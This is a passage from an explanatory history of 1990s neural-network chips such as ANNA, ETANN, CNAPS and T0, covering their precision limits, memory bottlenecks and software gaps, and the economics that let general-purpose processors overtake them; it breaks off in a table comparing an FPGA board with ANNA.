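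Analog arithmetic at such low precision used very little power. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a chip with the same layout of 256 neurons and 128 connections each, but with binary weights. Bell Labs reported more than 100 billion connections per second on less than 0.8 watts, or at least 250 billion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 reached about 17 billion operations per second per watt. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers and its figure includes the whole board, so the comparison does not show that the older chip had better circuits, but it does show how much energy a designer could save in 1990 by building only what a very simple network needed.

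ANNA (Analog Neural Network Arithmetic unit) was the most complete of the four. *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, by Säckinger, Boser and Jackel, describes a die of 4.5 by 7 millimetres with 180,000 transistors. The chip stored each of its 4,096 weights as electric charge on a capacitor. Because the charge leaked, the chip kept rewriting the weights from an external memory through two 6-bit converters. It multiplied each 3-bit digital input by an analog weight, summed the resulting currents on a wire and converted the total to a 3-bit digital output. It therefore looked like an ordinary digital chip to the rest of the system.

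ANNA was also programmable, with instructions for refreshing weights, shifting in new data, storing data, calculating and reading out results. One calculation instruction computed eight weighted sums and applied the neurons' non-linear function to each. Boser, Säckinger and colleagues (1991) reported up to 2,000 simultaneous multiplications and additions in *An analog neural network processor and its application to high-speed character recognition*. The chip could run networks with many more than 4,096 connections by reusing its circuits for one part of the network after another.

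The main test was a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits from postal zip codes, with more than 130,000 connections. By LeCun's account, ANNA ran it in about a millisecond, some 500 times faster than the best workstations. That works out at

130,000 connections / 0.001 seconds = 130 million connections per second,

or only about 3% of ANNA's peak of 4 billion.

The factor of 500 also depends on what ANNA is compared with. It implies that the workstation handled about 260,000 connections per second. Säckinger, Boser and Jackel put ANNA on a circuit board with a digital signal processor, a programmable chip for audio and similar signals, and measured about 3 million connections per second for the signal processor alone. ANNA was about 43 times as fast as the signal processor on the digit network. Across different tasks, the board with ANNA reached 30 to 400 million connections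 per second, or 10 to 100 times the speed of the signal processor. The board's speed was limited by how fast the signal processor could supply ANNA with data and instructions. The three engineers expected special control circuits to make the board up to ten times faster, which would have brought its best result close to ANNA's peak.

They also tested whether such coarse numbers hurt accuracy:

| Version of the digit network | Errors | Digits rejected to get errors down to 1% |
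|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| On ANNA and the signal processor | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| The same, after retraining | 4.9% | 11.5% |

Retraining brought the error rate back to its full-precision level. The last column matters more for a postal service, which would rather have a person read a doubtful digit than send a letter to the wrong town. On that measure, ANNA remained slightly worse even after retraining, and people would have had to read about a quarter more digits. *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (Säckinger, Boser and colleagues, 1992) reports essentially the same error rate as in a 32-bit simulation, at 1,000 characters per second.

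### Intel's ETANN

Intel announced the 80170, or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), in 1989. It put the chip on sale, whereas Bell Labs had built its chips for research. The idea for the 80170 came from a recruiting trip to the California Institute of Technology in the winter of 1987–88, where, according to the Computer History Museum, two Intel managers talked to Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, about neural networks. One of them, Bruce McCormick, spent the flight home thinking of ways to build such networks out of Intel's memory chips.

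ETANN had 64 neurons and 10,240 weights. Like flash memory, it stored each weight as charge on a floating gate, a conductor surrounded by insulation. Unlike ANNA's capacitors, a floating gate keeps its charge for years without power, so the chip needed no circuits to refresh the weights.

According to WikiChip's *ETANN*, an analog multiplier at each connection produced a current proportional to the input times the weight, and a wire collected the currents for each neuron. Sixty-four further circuits then applied the non-linear function. The weights formed two arrays, each with 4,096 ordinary weights and 1,024 bias weights. The chip could run a two-layer network by holding the first array's results in buffers and then sending them through the second array, using the same 64 neurons. Eight chips wired together provided 81,920 weights.

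The chip could evaluate two billion connections per second and used at most two watts. According to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*, a typical high-end PC at the time had an Intel 80386 processor running at up to 20 million cycles per second. The 80386 needed many cycles for each multiply-accumulate, but even at one per cycle it would have been 100 times slower than the chip.

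Changing a weight on ETANN took hundreds of microseconds, while the chip could evaluate 200,000 connections in 100 microseconds. Repeated rewriting also wore out the floating gates. ETANN could not train itself, so Intel sold a system that connected it to a PC, which ran the training algorithm and loaded the weights onto the chip.

Kidder and Seligson (1993), in *Fast Recognition of Noisy Digits*, tested ETANN on blurred images of printed digits. They trained a small network in software, copied the weights to the chip and then adjusted them, because the real circuits did not behave exactly like the simulated ones. On 1,000 test characters, the chip got 0.9% wrong and rejected another 3.7%. The result shows that analog weights were accurate enough for this task, though it was easier than ANNA's task of reading handwritten zip codes. WikiChip gives the precision of ETANN's weighted sums as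 6 bits, while Misra and Saha put the chip's accuracy at 4 bits.

*Neurocomputing hardware* (Hammerstrom and Rehfuss, 1993) gives two more commercial examples besides ETANN: a character-reading chip from Synaptics and a digital machine called CNAPS. Synaptics' I1000, the subject of *A Neural Network Classifier for the I1000 OCR Chip*, read the line of account numbers along the bottom of a bank check as a shop assistant swiped it through a slot. The chip contained both the light sensors and the neural network.

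### Digital machines

Digital neural-network chips were larger and slower than analog ones with the same number of weights, but they gave exact results and designers could use standard manufacturing methods. An early commercial example, the MD1220 from Micro Devices, had eight neurons and evaluated about nine million connections per second.

The company Adaptive Solutions built CNAPS from chips with 64 small processors each. According to Misra and Saha, every processor had a multiplier for 9-bit and 16-bit whole numbers, a 32-bit register for the running sum and four kilobytes of memory for weights. A shared control unit sent the same instruction to all of them at once. To run a layer of 64 neurons, each processor stored the weights of one neuron. The machine broadcast the inputs to all 64 processors one at a time, and each processor multiplied the input by its own weight for that input and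 added the product to its sum. The chip used each input 64 times and kept the weights in its own memory throughout.

This arrangement saves a great deal of circuitry because only one control unit has to fetch and decode instructions.

Siemens designed the MA-16, a chip that multiplied matrices in four-by-four blocks of 16-bit numbers and kept running sums in 48 bits. Siemens used it in its SYNAPSE-1 computer. Intel returned to neural networks with the digital Ni1000. At Berkeley, Krste Asanović and colleagues designed T0, a microprocessor whose vector instructions each applied one operation to a whole row of numbers. They had earlier simulated training at reduced precision to help choose T0's arithmetic.

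Reetuparna Das, writing for SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, names 17 neural-network machines of this period from the United States, Europe and Japan. Her list does not include the machines in a 1988 table. Not all of them performed well. Misra and Saha cite a test of two commercial machines on a small problem, in which most training runs were slower than on a workstation or only moderately faster.

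### How a systolic array works

Das singles out MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, because its layout closely resembles that of recent AI chips. It was a systolic array of up to 40 by 40 simple processors. Each handled numbers one bit at a time, which kept the circuit small and let users choose the precision.

In a systolic array, each cell takes numbers from its neighbours on one side, does a multiply-accumulate and passes the numbers on to its neighbours on the other side. All the cells do this in step. In one common arrangement, a grid of two by two cells can multiply these matrices:

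| First matrix | Second matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The rows of the first matrix enter from the left. The numbers 1 and 2 go into the top row of cells, one per step, and 3 and 4 go into the bottom row, starting one step later. The columns of the second matrix enter from above. The numbers 5 and 7 go into the left column of cells, and 6 and 8 go into the right column, again starting one step later. Each cell multiplies the two numbers that reach it, adds the product to its sum, and sends one number to the right and the other down.

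| Step | Top left cell | Top right cell | Bottom left cell | Bottom right cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | |
| 3 | 19 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 43 | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The delayed start makes the right numbers meet. In step 3, for example, the 3 reaches the bottom right cell from the left just as the 6 reaches it from above.

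The calculation takes eight multiplications. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory each time would need 16 fetches, but the array needs only eight because it uses every number twice. The saving grows with the size of the array. Multiplying two 40-by-40 matrices takes 64,000 multiplications, which would require 128,000 fetches on that processor. An array of 40 by 40 cells fetches each of the 3,200 numbers once and uses it 40 times.

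The cells in the example are busy only half the time, since they wait for the first numbers to arrive and later for the last cell to finish. A longer stream of data fills these gaps, because the next pair of matrices can enter directly behind the first. Misra and Saha consider systolic arrays a good match for neural networks because neural networks involve a large amount of uniform work and the array needs little data from outside.

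### Design ideas that came back

These machines already had many features of today's AI chips, such as the systolic array at the core of Google's Tensor Processing Unit. The MA-16 worked on four-by-four matrices with the same number of bits per value as the matrix instruction of Nvidia's V100, although Nvidia's values were floating-point. ANNA's calculation instruction had up to 2,000 multiply-accumulates under way at once, about 30 times the 64 covered by the V100's instruction.

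Low precision was common too. ANNA's 6-bit weights and 3-bit activations are close to the 4-bit formats of current GPUs, and each of its neurons had a 4-bit scale factor, similar to those in Nvidia's NVFP4. Retraining a network also worked to compensate for ANNA's low precision, and Nvidia recommends the same method to compensate for weights removed by sparsity.

Designers in the 1990s also understood that moving data could take longer than arithmetic. Net32K and ANNA used shift registers, CNAPS used local memories, and MANTRA I passed numbers between cells, all of which reduced accesses to external memory.

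Das found no sign of multithreading, an important feature of GPUs, in the old chips. A GPU keeps many streams of work ready and switches to another whenever one has to wait for data. Das suggests that current networks, which are much larger, have made this necessary.

### What became of the machines

The Smithsonian Institution now holds the Mark I Perceptron, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. The title refers to mid-1960s film in which the machine classifies the long-haired Beatle as a woman and a researcher corrects it. Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn* reports that the Smithsonian has also held two Adalines since 2018, and the Computer History Museum has another Adaline and a panel of Tobermory's magnetic cores.

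ETANN had a few users. Engineers put 12 of the chips into a computer for real-time image processing and eight into a music synthesizer, and at least one military project tried to build a missile seeker around it. ETANN's developers told the columnist John C. Dvorak, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." One of them, Mark Holler, recently gave a pair of the chips to the Computer History Museum.

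The H1 experiment, which studied collisions between electrons and protons, used CNAPS boards to help decide in real time which collisions to record. MANTRA I remained a research machine, and speech researchers used T0 to train their networks.

WikiChip reports that ETANN is considered the first successful commercial neural-network chip, but LeCun writes that none of the dedicated designs from before the era of programmable GPUs succeeded. Both claims can be right, since ETANN worked and Intel sold it, but it did not lead to a lasting line of products.

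Net32K and ANNA came close to everyday use in machines that read postal envelopes and bank checks, but AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, ran the networks as software on programmable signal processors instead. LeCun estimates that by the late 1990s his team's neural-network system was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank checks in the United States.

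## The engineering obstacles the early chips met

LeCun concludes from the fate of the Bell Labs chips that exotic circuits are hard to bring to market and that the speed of the whole system matters considerably more than the speed of one chip. The early chips were held up waiting for data, and many were too imprecise for training. Some suited only one type of network, most sped up only part of a task, and nearly all lacked software. By about 1995 engineers had workable answers to most of these problems, so the problems explain only part of the later delay.

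### Getting the weights to the arithmetic units

A chip exchanges data with the outside world through metal pins, and in the early 1990s those pins were far slower than the arithmetic inside. Each CNAPS chip had 64 processors, and each processor could do 25 million multiply-accumulates per second. If every one of them needed a new 16-bit weight each time, the chip had to take in

64 × 2 bytes × 25 million = 3.2 billion bytes per second.

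The chip's 8-bit input bus carried 25 million bytes per second, 1/128 of what the processors needed. If the weights had been stored off the chip, the processors would have been idle more than 99% of the time. A cache would not have helped. This small, fast memory speeds up most programs by keeping data they will soon use again, but a network goes through all its weights before it returns to the first.

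Adaptive Solutions therefore gave each processor 4,096 bytes of its own memory, enough for about 131,000 weights per chip. In *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, McCartor simulated eight chips running a network with 1,900 inputs, 500 middle-layer neurons and 12 outputs. By McCartor's figures, the processors did useful work in about 76% of the available cycles. But the network fitted the machine almost perfectly, with one neuron for each of the 512 processors, and each middle-layer neuron's weights took up 3,800 of its processor's 4,096 bytes.

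Training makes the problem worse because the backward pass needs the weights in a different place. In the forward pass, each output neuron uses the weights on its own inputs. In the backward pass, the middle neurons need those same weights to compute their share of the error. McCartor stored a second copy of the output weights with the middle neurons. This took little extra memory because there were only 6,000 output weights, but a network with more layers would need a second copy of nearly all its weights.

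A Berkeley speech network with 342 inputs, 4,000 middle neurons and 61 outputs had 1.6 million weights, which would have filled more than 12 CNAPS chips. One CNAPS controller could run only eight. The T0 team kept the weights outside the chip and gave it eight multipliers to match its 128-bit memory connection, which could deliver eight 16-bit weights per cycle. In *SPERT-II*, Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues measured 276 million connections per second on the speech network, or 86% of the chip's peak. ANNA had reached 3% of its peak on handwritten digits.

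Engineers could thus keep a chip's multipliers busy only by limiting either their number or the size of the network. They could have eased this trade-off by applying each weight to a batch of examples, as operators of language models do now. But Berkeley's speech researchers updated the weights after every example, so they had no batches.

Slow memory also held back general-purpose computers. A SPARCstation, a common workstation of the time, ran the large speech network a third more slowly per connection than a small one, probably because the large network's weights no longer fitted in its one-megabyte cache. Since the problem wasn't unique to dedicated chips, it is a poor explanation for why they lost to other kinds.

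### How many bits learning needs

ANNA could read digits with 6-bit weights because rounding made some weights slightly too high and others slightly too low, so the errors partly canceled in the weighted sum. This cancellation does not protect training from rounding errors.

An 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 has 256 possible values, so it moves in steps of 2/256, or about 0.0078. If a training example produces a correction of 0.001, the nearest available value is the one the weight already has, so the chip rounds the correction to zero. After 500 such corrections, the weight should have moved by 0.5, but it is still where it started. A 16-bit weight with the same range has steps of about 0.00003, so each correction moves it by about 33 steps.

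Several groups tried to find out how many bits were enough. Krste Asanović and Nelson Morgan reported in 1991 that networks trained about as well with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the neurons' outputs) as with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Holt and Baker (1991) found that training with whole numbers worked as well as training with floating-point numbers on all but one of the benchmark problems they used, which came from a collection at Carnegie Mellon University.

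According to Misra and Saha, Holt and Hwang's mathematical analysis in *Finite precision error analysis of neural network hardware implementations* (1993) found that 16 bits were enough for backpropagation in a two-layer network and that at least 12 might be essential. The analysis assumed, among other things, that inputs were evenly distributed. In simulations with a different training method, learning tended to fail abruptly below about 13 bits.

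CNAPS and T0 both used 16-bit weights. On CNAPS the weights ranged from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.00024, so a correction of 0.001 moved a weight by four steps. Both chips also had wide accumulators, the registers that hold the running sum. Multiplying an 8-bit number by a 16-bit one can give a 24-bit result, and adding 256 such results can require eight more bits, so the sum fits in a 32-bit accumulator. A 16-bit accumulator would overflow or lose the smallest contributions.

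Stochastic rounding gets by with fewer bits. The chip rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close the exact number is to each neighbour. In the example above, a correction of 0.001 is 12.8% of a step. The chip therefore moves the weight by a full step 12.8% of the time and leaves it alone otherwise. After 500 corrections it has moved the weight by 64 steps on average, and

64 × 0.0078 ≈ 0.5,

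which is the correct total. The randomness adds some error, and about two times in three the weight ends up having moved by between 0.44 and 0.56. Researchers had shown by 1992 that this method, together with rescaling the numbers during training, allowed reliable learning with weights of only 7 bits. It requires a supply of random numbers, though, and CNAPS had no circuit to generate them.

Digital chips had sufficient precision almost from the start, although much shorter number formats took longer to get working. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) was the first successful demonstration of 8-bit training.

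Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256 one-bit products, while ANNA's 6-bit weights and 3-bit inputs needed the equivalent of 18, so a chip precise enough for training had room for far fewer multipliers than one that could only run finished networks. But researchers most needed help with training, which ANNA and ETANN did not speed up. LeCun recalls that the usual workstations managed about 10 million floating-point operations per second, and that training a simple convolutional network to read handwriting could take weeks.

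### Noise, drift and conversion in analog circuits

In a digital circuit, a voltage that is slightly too low still counts as a 1, and the next circuit restores it to its full value. An analog circuit doesn't correct the voltage this way, so every disturbance changes the number it represents. A 6-bit weight has 64 levels, each 1.6% of the full range, and an error of more than half a level turns it into a different weight. For 12 bits, the lowest precision that Holt and Hwang thought might be enough for training, the largest tolerable error is about 0.01% of the range.

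Some of the errors came from electrical noise, which varies from moment to moment. Others arose because stored charge leaks away and transistors behave differently as they warm up, so a weight can drift even if it was correct at first. Manufacturing also leaves small differences between circuits with identical designs, which is why Kidder and Seligson had to adjust their trained weights after loading them onto ETANN. A company can load the same weights into a thousand digital chips, but it may have to test and adjust each analog chip, and the adjustment has to hold across the temperatures and supply voltages that customers use.

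Training on the chip would have let the network adapt to these differences, but ETANN's weights changed too slowly. At 300 microseconds per weight, rewriting all 10,240 weights one after another took about three seconds. A training run with 100,000 such updates would have taken three and a half days and worn out the floating gates that stored the weights.

Analog chips also had to exchange data with digital computers. An array with N inputs and N outputs contains N² weights but needs only 2N signal conversions, so the number of conversions per multiply-accumulate is

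2N / N² = 2 / N.

A 12-by-12 resistor array like Bell Labs' needs one conversion for every six multiply-accumulates, and a 64-by-64 array needs one for every 32. Larger arrays do more arithmetic per conversion, but they also add up more currents, which produces a wider range of results. The exact sum of 64 products of 6-bit weights and 3-bit inputs can take 15 bits. ANNA kept only 3 of them, which was enough for the next layer of a digit-reading network but would have been too few for calculating small corrections to weights.

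ANNA's accuracy on digits shows that engineers could overcome analog errors in inference, at least for one well-chosen task. They had less success when an analog circuit had to work within a larger system. *UC Berkeley's Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997), the final report of the project that produced T0, describes an analog chip that prepared sound for a speech recognizer, much as the inner ear does. On a test with 13 words spoken over the telephone, the recognizer got 4% wrong with the chip and 2% wrong with the best software. The error rate was very high with background noise. The Berkeley team blamed the mismatch between the new chip and a recognizer that hundreds of researchers had spent decades tuning for conventional sound processing.

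The appeal of analog circuits was their low power. One of these artificial ears ran on a few microwatts, little enough for a small watch battery to last for years. But analog circuits soon became unnecessary for speed, because within two years of ANNA, according to LeCun, engineers could run convolutional networks just as fast on FPGAs, digital chips whose circuits users can rearrange.

Reetuparna Das wrote in a SIGARCH retrospective on the old chips, after interest in AI hardware had revived, that precision was still a concern with analog computing. Today's 4-bit formats should make inference easier for analog chips, since an error of up to 3% of the range does not change a 4-bit weight, but the chips still need converters and still differ from one another. Analog had not displaced digital arithmetic in the main market by the end of 2025, when most spending on AI chips went to Nvidia's digital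 Blackwell GPUs.

### Chips tied to one kind of network

Designing and manufacturing a chip took years, and researchers changed their networks much more often than that. LeCun writes that some early designs were too inflexible and others served types of network with no proven practical use. Intel's Ni1000, for example, ran radial basis function networks, which classify an input by its distance from stored examples, unlike the deep networks that later succeeded.

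McLellan (2018), in *Accelerating AI*, reports a talk in which Asanović described joining the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley as a graduate student. Researchers there were training speech networks on a machine made of digital signal processors. It was fast and flexible but cost more than $100,000, too much to give one to each researcher. The group started designing custom chips, using a service that made tiny test chips for $500 each. Before the engineers had finished, the speech researchers came up with a new type of network that needed completely different chips, so the engineers decided to make the next design programmable.

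Asanović had already worked on a computer whose performance suffered because its design followed a fashion in AI. In the late 1980s, the British company GEC was building it with 170,000 tiny processors to run Prolog and LISP, programming languages that many people then expected AI to depend on. Asanović and others found that programs ran more than a hundred times faster when they avoided both languages and controlled the hardware directly.

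A programmable chip solves this problem but loses some speed. Wawrzynek and colleagues conceded that Siemens' more specialized MA-16 had room for more multiply-add units and might outperform T0 on some applications. Many designers accepted that loss, and *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks* (Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn, 1996), a survey of the digital machines, identified a trend towards more general designs.

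### The rest of the program

A check-reading machine has to find the amount on the check and separate its digits before a network can recognize them. A chip that speeds up only the network leaves the time for these other steps unchanged. If the network takes up a share p of the original running time and the chip runs it s times faster, Amdahl's Law gives the speedup of the whole program as

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

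| Share of the program on the chip | Speedup of that share | Speedup of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 times | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 20 times | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 500 times | 9.8 times |
| 95% | unlimited | 20 times |

By this measure, a fairly slow chip that can run most of a program speeds up the program more than an extremely fast one that can run only a fifth of it. Extra chip speed also adds little beyond a certain point. If the chip runs 90% of the program, raising its speedup on that part from 500 times to 5,000 would raise the speedup of the whole program only from 9.8 times to just under 10.

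The T0 team at UC Berkeley began by studying this problem. They found that speech recognizers spent a significant part of their time on work that involved no neural network, such as cleaning up the sound and working out the most likely sequence of words. The team called the resulting limit "Amdahl's Law for Neurocomputing" and decided against building a chip only for networks. T0 combined a complete general-purpose processor with a vector unit that could also speed up other kinds of calculation. Säckinger and colleagues had dealt with the problem at the circuit-board level, by pairing ANNA with a signal processor that handled the steps before and after the network.

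Even inside a network, some work is hard to speed up. A layer with n neurons and n inputs needs n² multiply-accumulates but only n evaluations of the non-linear function. Suppose one evaluation takes as long as 20 multiply-accumulates. With 100 neurons, the evaluations take up 17% of the time, so a chip that speeds up only the multiply-accumulates could never make the layer more than 6 times faster. With 1,000 neurons, they take up only 2%, and the limit rises to 51 times. Amdahl's Law therefore limited the small networks of 1990 more than it limits today's.

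### Software that everyone had to write alone

A buyer of a neural-network chip in 1990 could not download a standard program to run on it. In 1987, LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou began writing their own neural-network simulator, including a version of the LISP language to control it. Few companies released their code then, and the simulator became freely available only in 2002, when hardly anyone was still interested in neural networks. LeCun says the field lost popularity in the mid-1990s partly because flexible simulators took so much effort to write and institutions were reluctant to share them.

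Existing compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, could not produce code for a new chip. The Berkeley group's first programmable design, SPERT, used very long instructions that specified what each part of the chip did in every cycle. Compilers for it would have been extremely complex, and writing the instructions by hand was nearly impossible. A later version with more arithmetic units would also have needed a new instruction set. According to McLellan, someone asked "who's going to write all the software?" while the group was working on SPERT and planning another processor.

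The group scrapped the design and based T0 on MIPS, a commercial processor design that already had good compilers and debuggers. A MIPS licence would have cost $2 million, so the engineers built their own version without the patented parts, which they did not need. They also wrote an operating system, a library of fast matrix routines and a training program called QuickNet. QuickNet ran on ordinary workstations too, so researchers could move their work between those and T0.

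The software was good enough for T0's builders but still incomplete. Programmers could use the vector unit only through the library or by writing low-level instructions. Other machines were harder to program. Siemens' SYNAPSE-1, for example, required the programmer to coordinate several separate streams of instructions. After testing two commercial machines, Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn concluded that supporting software was only beginning to reach the versatility many researchers would need.

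According to McLellan's report of the talk, Asanović later told chip designers that a system that is hard to program will not have software, and that without software "you don't have an accelerator".

### CNAPS and T0 as a test of the explanation

If engineering faults were the main reason early chips failed, machines without those faults should have lasted. CNAPS and T0 are close to a fair test of this because both were digital and programmable, had enough precision for training, and came with compilers.

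CNAPS still had some of the old weaknesses. It relied on a separate controller chip and a host computer, and networks too large for its internal memory had to go through its narrow input bus. Sharp and Mitsubishi nevertheless used it to build experimental systems that read printed Japanese. These recognized about 4,000 characters in 50 fonts with more than 99% accuracy, while commercial systems of the time managed about 96%. Adaptive Solutions also sold CNAPS to speed up Photoshop.

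T0 is the stronger test. The first chips from the factory worked, and Wawrzynek and colleagues compared T0 with two commercial workstations on real speech networks. The speeds below are in millions of connections evaluated per second for inference and millions of weights updated per second for training.

| Task | T0 | SPARCstation 20 | IBM RS/6000 | T0's lead over the IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small speech network, inference | 181 | 17.6 | 43.0 | 4.2 times |
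| Large speech network, inference | 276 | 11.3 | 45.1 | 6.1 times |
| Small speech network, training | 55.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 3.3 times |
| Large speech network, training | 78.7 | 4.2 | 17.2 | 4.6 times |

The workstation programs were carefully optimized by hand, so the comparison is fair. T0 was also fast enough to change how the group's speech researchers worked. In the project's later years, each of them had a T0 board in their workstation and used it to train networks with millions of weights. But the project built only a few dozen of these systems, and no commercial line of neural-network chips followed. McLellan reports that 35 boards went to nine sites in 1995, and the last one in serious use ran until 2004.

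Engineering problems explain fairly well why the analog and fixed-function chips failed. The chips could not train networks, or could not adapt when researchers changed the networks, and they lost much of their speed in a complete system. Engineering does not explain the failure of T0, whose designers had dealt with nearly every problem on the list. T0 was only three to six times as fast as a high-end workstation on networks of a useful size, and on the smallest networks tested, the three computers performed about equally.

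Even a chip without engineering problems would have had few uses. According to LeCun, large training sets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition, because collecting and labelling data for other tasks cost more than it was worth.

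## Why mass-market processors beat custom neural-network chips

T0 failed for economic reasons. In the 1990s, general-purpose processors became ten times as fast every five or six years, and their makers spread the cost of each new design over millions of customers. A custom neural-network chip like T0 had few customers, and general-purpose processors caught up with its speed before sales could fund a successor.

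### How many chips a custom design has to sell

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip designed only to run its calculators. Intel instead built the 4004 (1971), a processor that could do a calculator's work by following a program, so customers with other programs could use the same chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe the cycle that followed. Sales paid for better processors, which attracted new kinds of customers, whose purchases paid for further improvements.

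Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer's choice between a custom chip and a general-purpose one. Designing a custom chip and getting it into production cost about $80 million in 2018 with the newest manufacturing technology, or about $30 million with an older one. They divided Intel's 2015 production costs by the number of processors it sold to estimate that each copy cost about $50 to make. To recover a $30 million design cost, a company has to add $30 to the price of each chip if it sells a million, or $3,000 if it sells only 10,000. Intel's fixed costs per processor are about as high as its production costs, so a general-purpose processor costs about $100 on the same basis.

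For the price of one custom chip, a buyer could instead buy a general-purpose processor and replace it with a faster one every four years until the money ran out. If the design costs F dollars and the company sells N chips, the money lasts for

T = 4 × (50 + F/N) / 100 years.

Throughout those years the custom chip stays as fast as it was on the first day, S times the speed of a general-purpose processor bought that day. General-purpose processors meanwhile improve by a fraction g each year. The custom chip is the better purchase if it does more work in total:

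S × T > ((1 + g)^T − 1) / ln(1 + g).

Suppose the design costs $30 million and the company sells 167,000 chips. Each one costs $230, which would keep the buyer in general-purpose processors for 9.2 years. A custom chip with a tenfold lead does 92 units of work in that time, where one unit is what the first general-purpose processor does in a year. If general-purpose processors improve by 48% a year, they do 91 units. The two purchases are almost equal, so 167,000 is the break-even volume. Thompson and Spanuth give these volumes for three sizes of lead:

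| Lead of the custom chip | Break-even sales at 48% a year | Break-even sales at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the microprocessor performance a dollar buys grew 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 29% a year from 2004 to 2008 and only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. When general-purpose processors were improving fastest, a custom chip that sold about 83,000 copies had to be 100 times as fast to be worth buying. By 2013 it needed to be only twice as fast.

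Economists dispute how to calculate this price index, and other measures show a milder slowdown. On SPECint, a standard set of test programs, processor speed grew 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22% a year afterwards. Buyers still noticed a change. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four.

The break-even volumes are also rough because they combine a 2018 design cost with the growth rates of earlier years, and designs were cheaper in the 1990s. The break-even volume is proportional to the design cost, so a chip that cost $3 million to design and had a tenfold lead would have needed sales of only 16,700 at the 48% rate. That is still far more than the 35 boards that went out with T0 in 1995.

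At low volumes, the model also compares chips over unrealistically long periods. A custom chip that sells 15,000 copies costs $2,050, enough to keep buying new general-purpose processors for 82 years. Someone training neural networks would more likely buy 20 processors at once and divide the work among them. For that buyer, a custom chip that is ten times as fast is worth buying if it costs less than ten ordinary processors, or $1,000. The price falls to that level at sales of about 32,000. That is far fewer than 167,000, but none of the 1990s neural-network chips described so far had a market of even 32,000.

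Rewriting software for a custom chip raises the break-even volume further. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 per line, assuming a programmer writes five lines an hour. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, which raises the break-even volume by about 3%. Microsoft Office has about 45 million lines, so rewriting it would add about $500 million and raise the volume almost 18-fold. Once a buyer has paid for the new software, the same expense discourages a return to general-purpose processors.

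### How long a lead lasts

A simpler calculation leaves out prices and gives the catch-up time, the number of years that general-purpose processors need to equal the speed of a given custom chip. If the custom chip starts out S times as fast and general-purpose processors improve by a fraction g each year, they draw level after t years, when (1 + g)^t = S. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln S / ln(1 + g).

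| Lead of the custom chip | At 48% a year | At 29% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 7 years |
| 10 times | 5.9 years | 9.0 years | 24 years |
| 100 times | 12 years | 18 years | 48 years |
| 500 times | 16 years | 24 years | 65 years |

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that performance per dollar has improved by less than 10% a year since 2008, so the last column is a lower limit. Speed alone improved by 22% a year after 2005, as measured by SPECint, and at that rate a tenfold lead lasts about 12 years.

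A custom chip loses part of its speed advantage before it goes on sale. Hooker (2020) estimates in *The Hardware Lottery* that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. If general-purpose processors improve by 48% a year, they become 2.7 times as fast in two and a half years. A custom chip designed to be ten times as fast as the processors available when development began is then less than four times as fast as those on sale at launch, and they catch up in under three and a half years. If processors improved by 10% a year, the chip would still be almost eight times as fast at launch.

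In *FPGA-based processor*, a patent filed in 1996, Cloutier complains that the technology of massively parallel computers was "often obsolete before they are commercially available" and that users often preferred the latest workstation, which was cheaper and easier to program.

High-end workstations, improving by 52% a year, should have closed T0's three- to sixfold lead in about three to four years, by about 1999.

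The formula assumes that the custom chip never gets a successor. Custom circuits also benefit from smaller transistors, so a company with enough sales can redesign its chip every few years and keep most of its lead. Those sales have to recover the cost of the present chip and pay for the next one.

Thompson and Spanuth contrast the shift toward general-purpose processors with the history of electric motors, which became more specialized. Around 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income, while the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. A century later nearly every appliance has its own motor, and a blender's is 350 times as powerful as a small fan's. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference to the slower improvement of motors, which never became so much better and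 cheaper that one model could suit every appliance.

### Why ANNA's lead disappeared early

ANNA, the Bell Labs chip for reading digits, is hard to reconcile with the formula. LeCun reports that it was 500 times faster than workstations, a lead that should have lasted 15 years if workstations improved 52% a year. But FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged, matched its speed after only two years.

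The gap may be longer than two years, but even four years is much less than 15. Boser and colleagues described ANNA in 1991, and Cloutier, Cosatto and colleagues presented a board of FPGAs for image processing and neural networks in *VIP* in February 1996.

Cloutier's patent compares that board with ANNA on a network for reading handwritten characters:

| Hardware | Time for the first three layers |
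|---|---|
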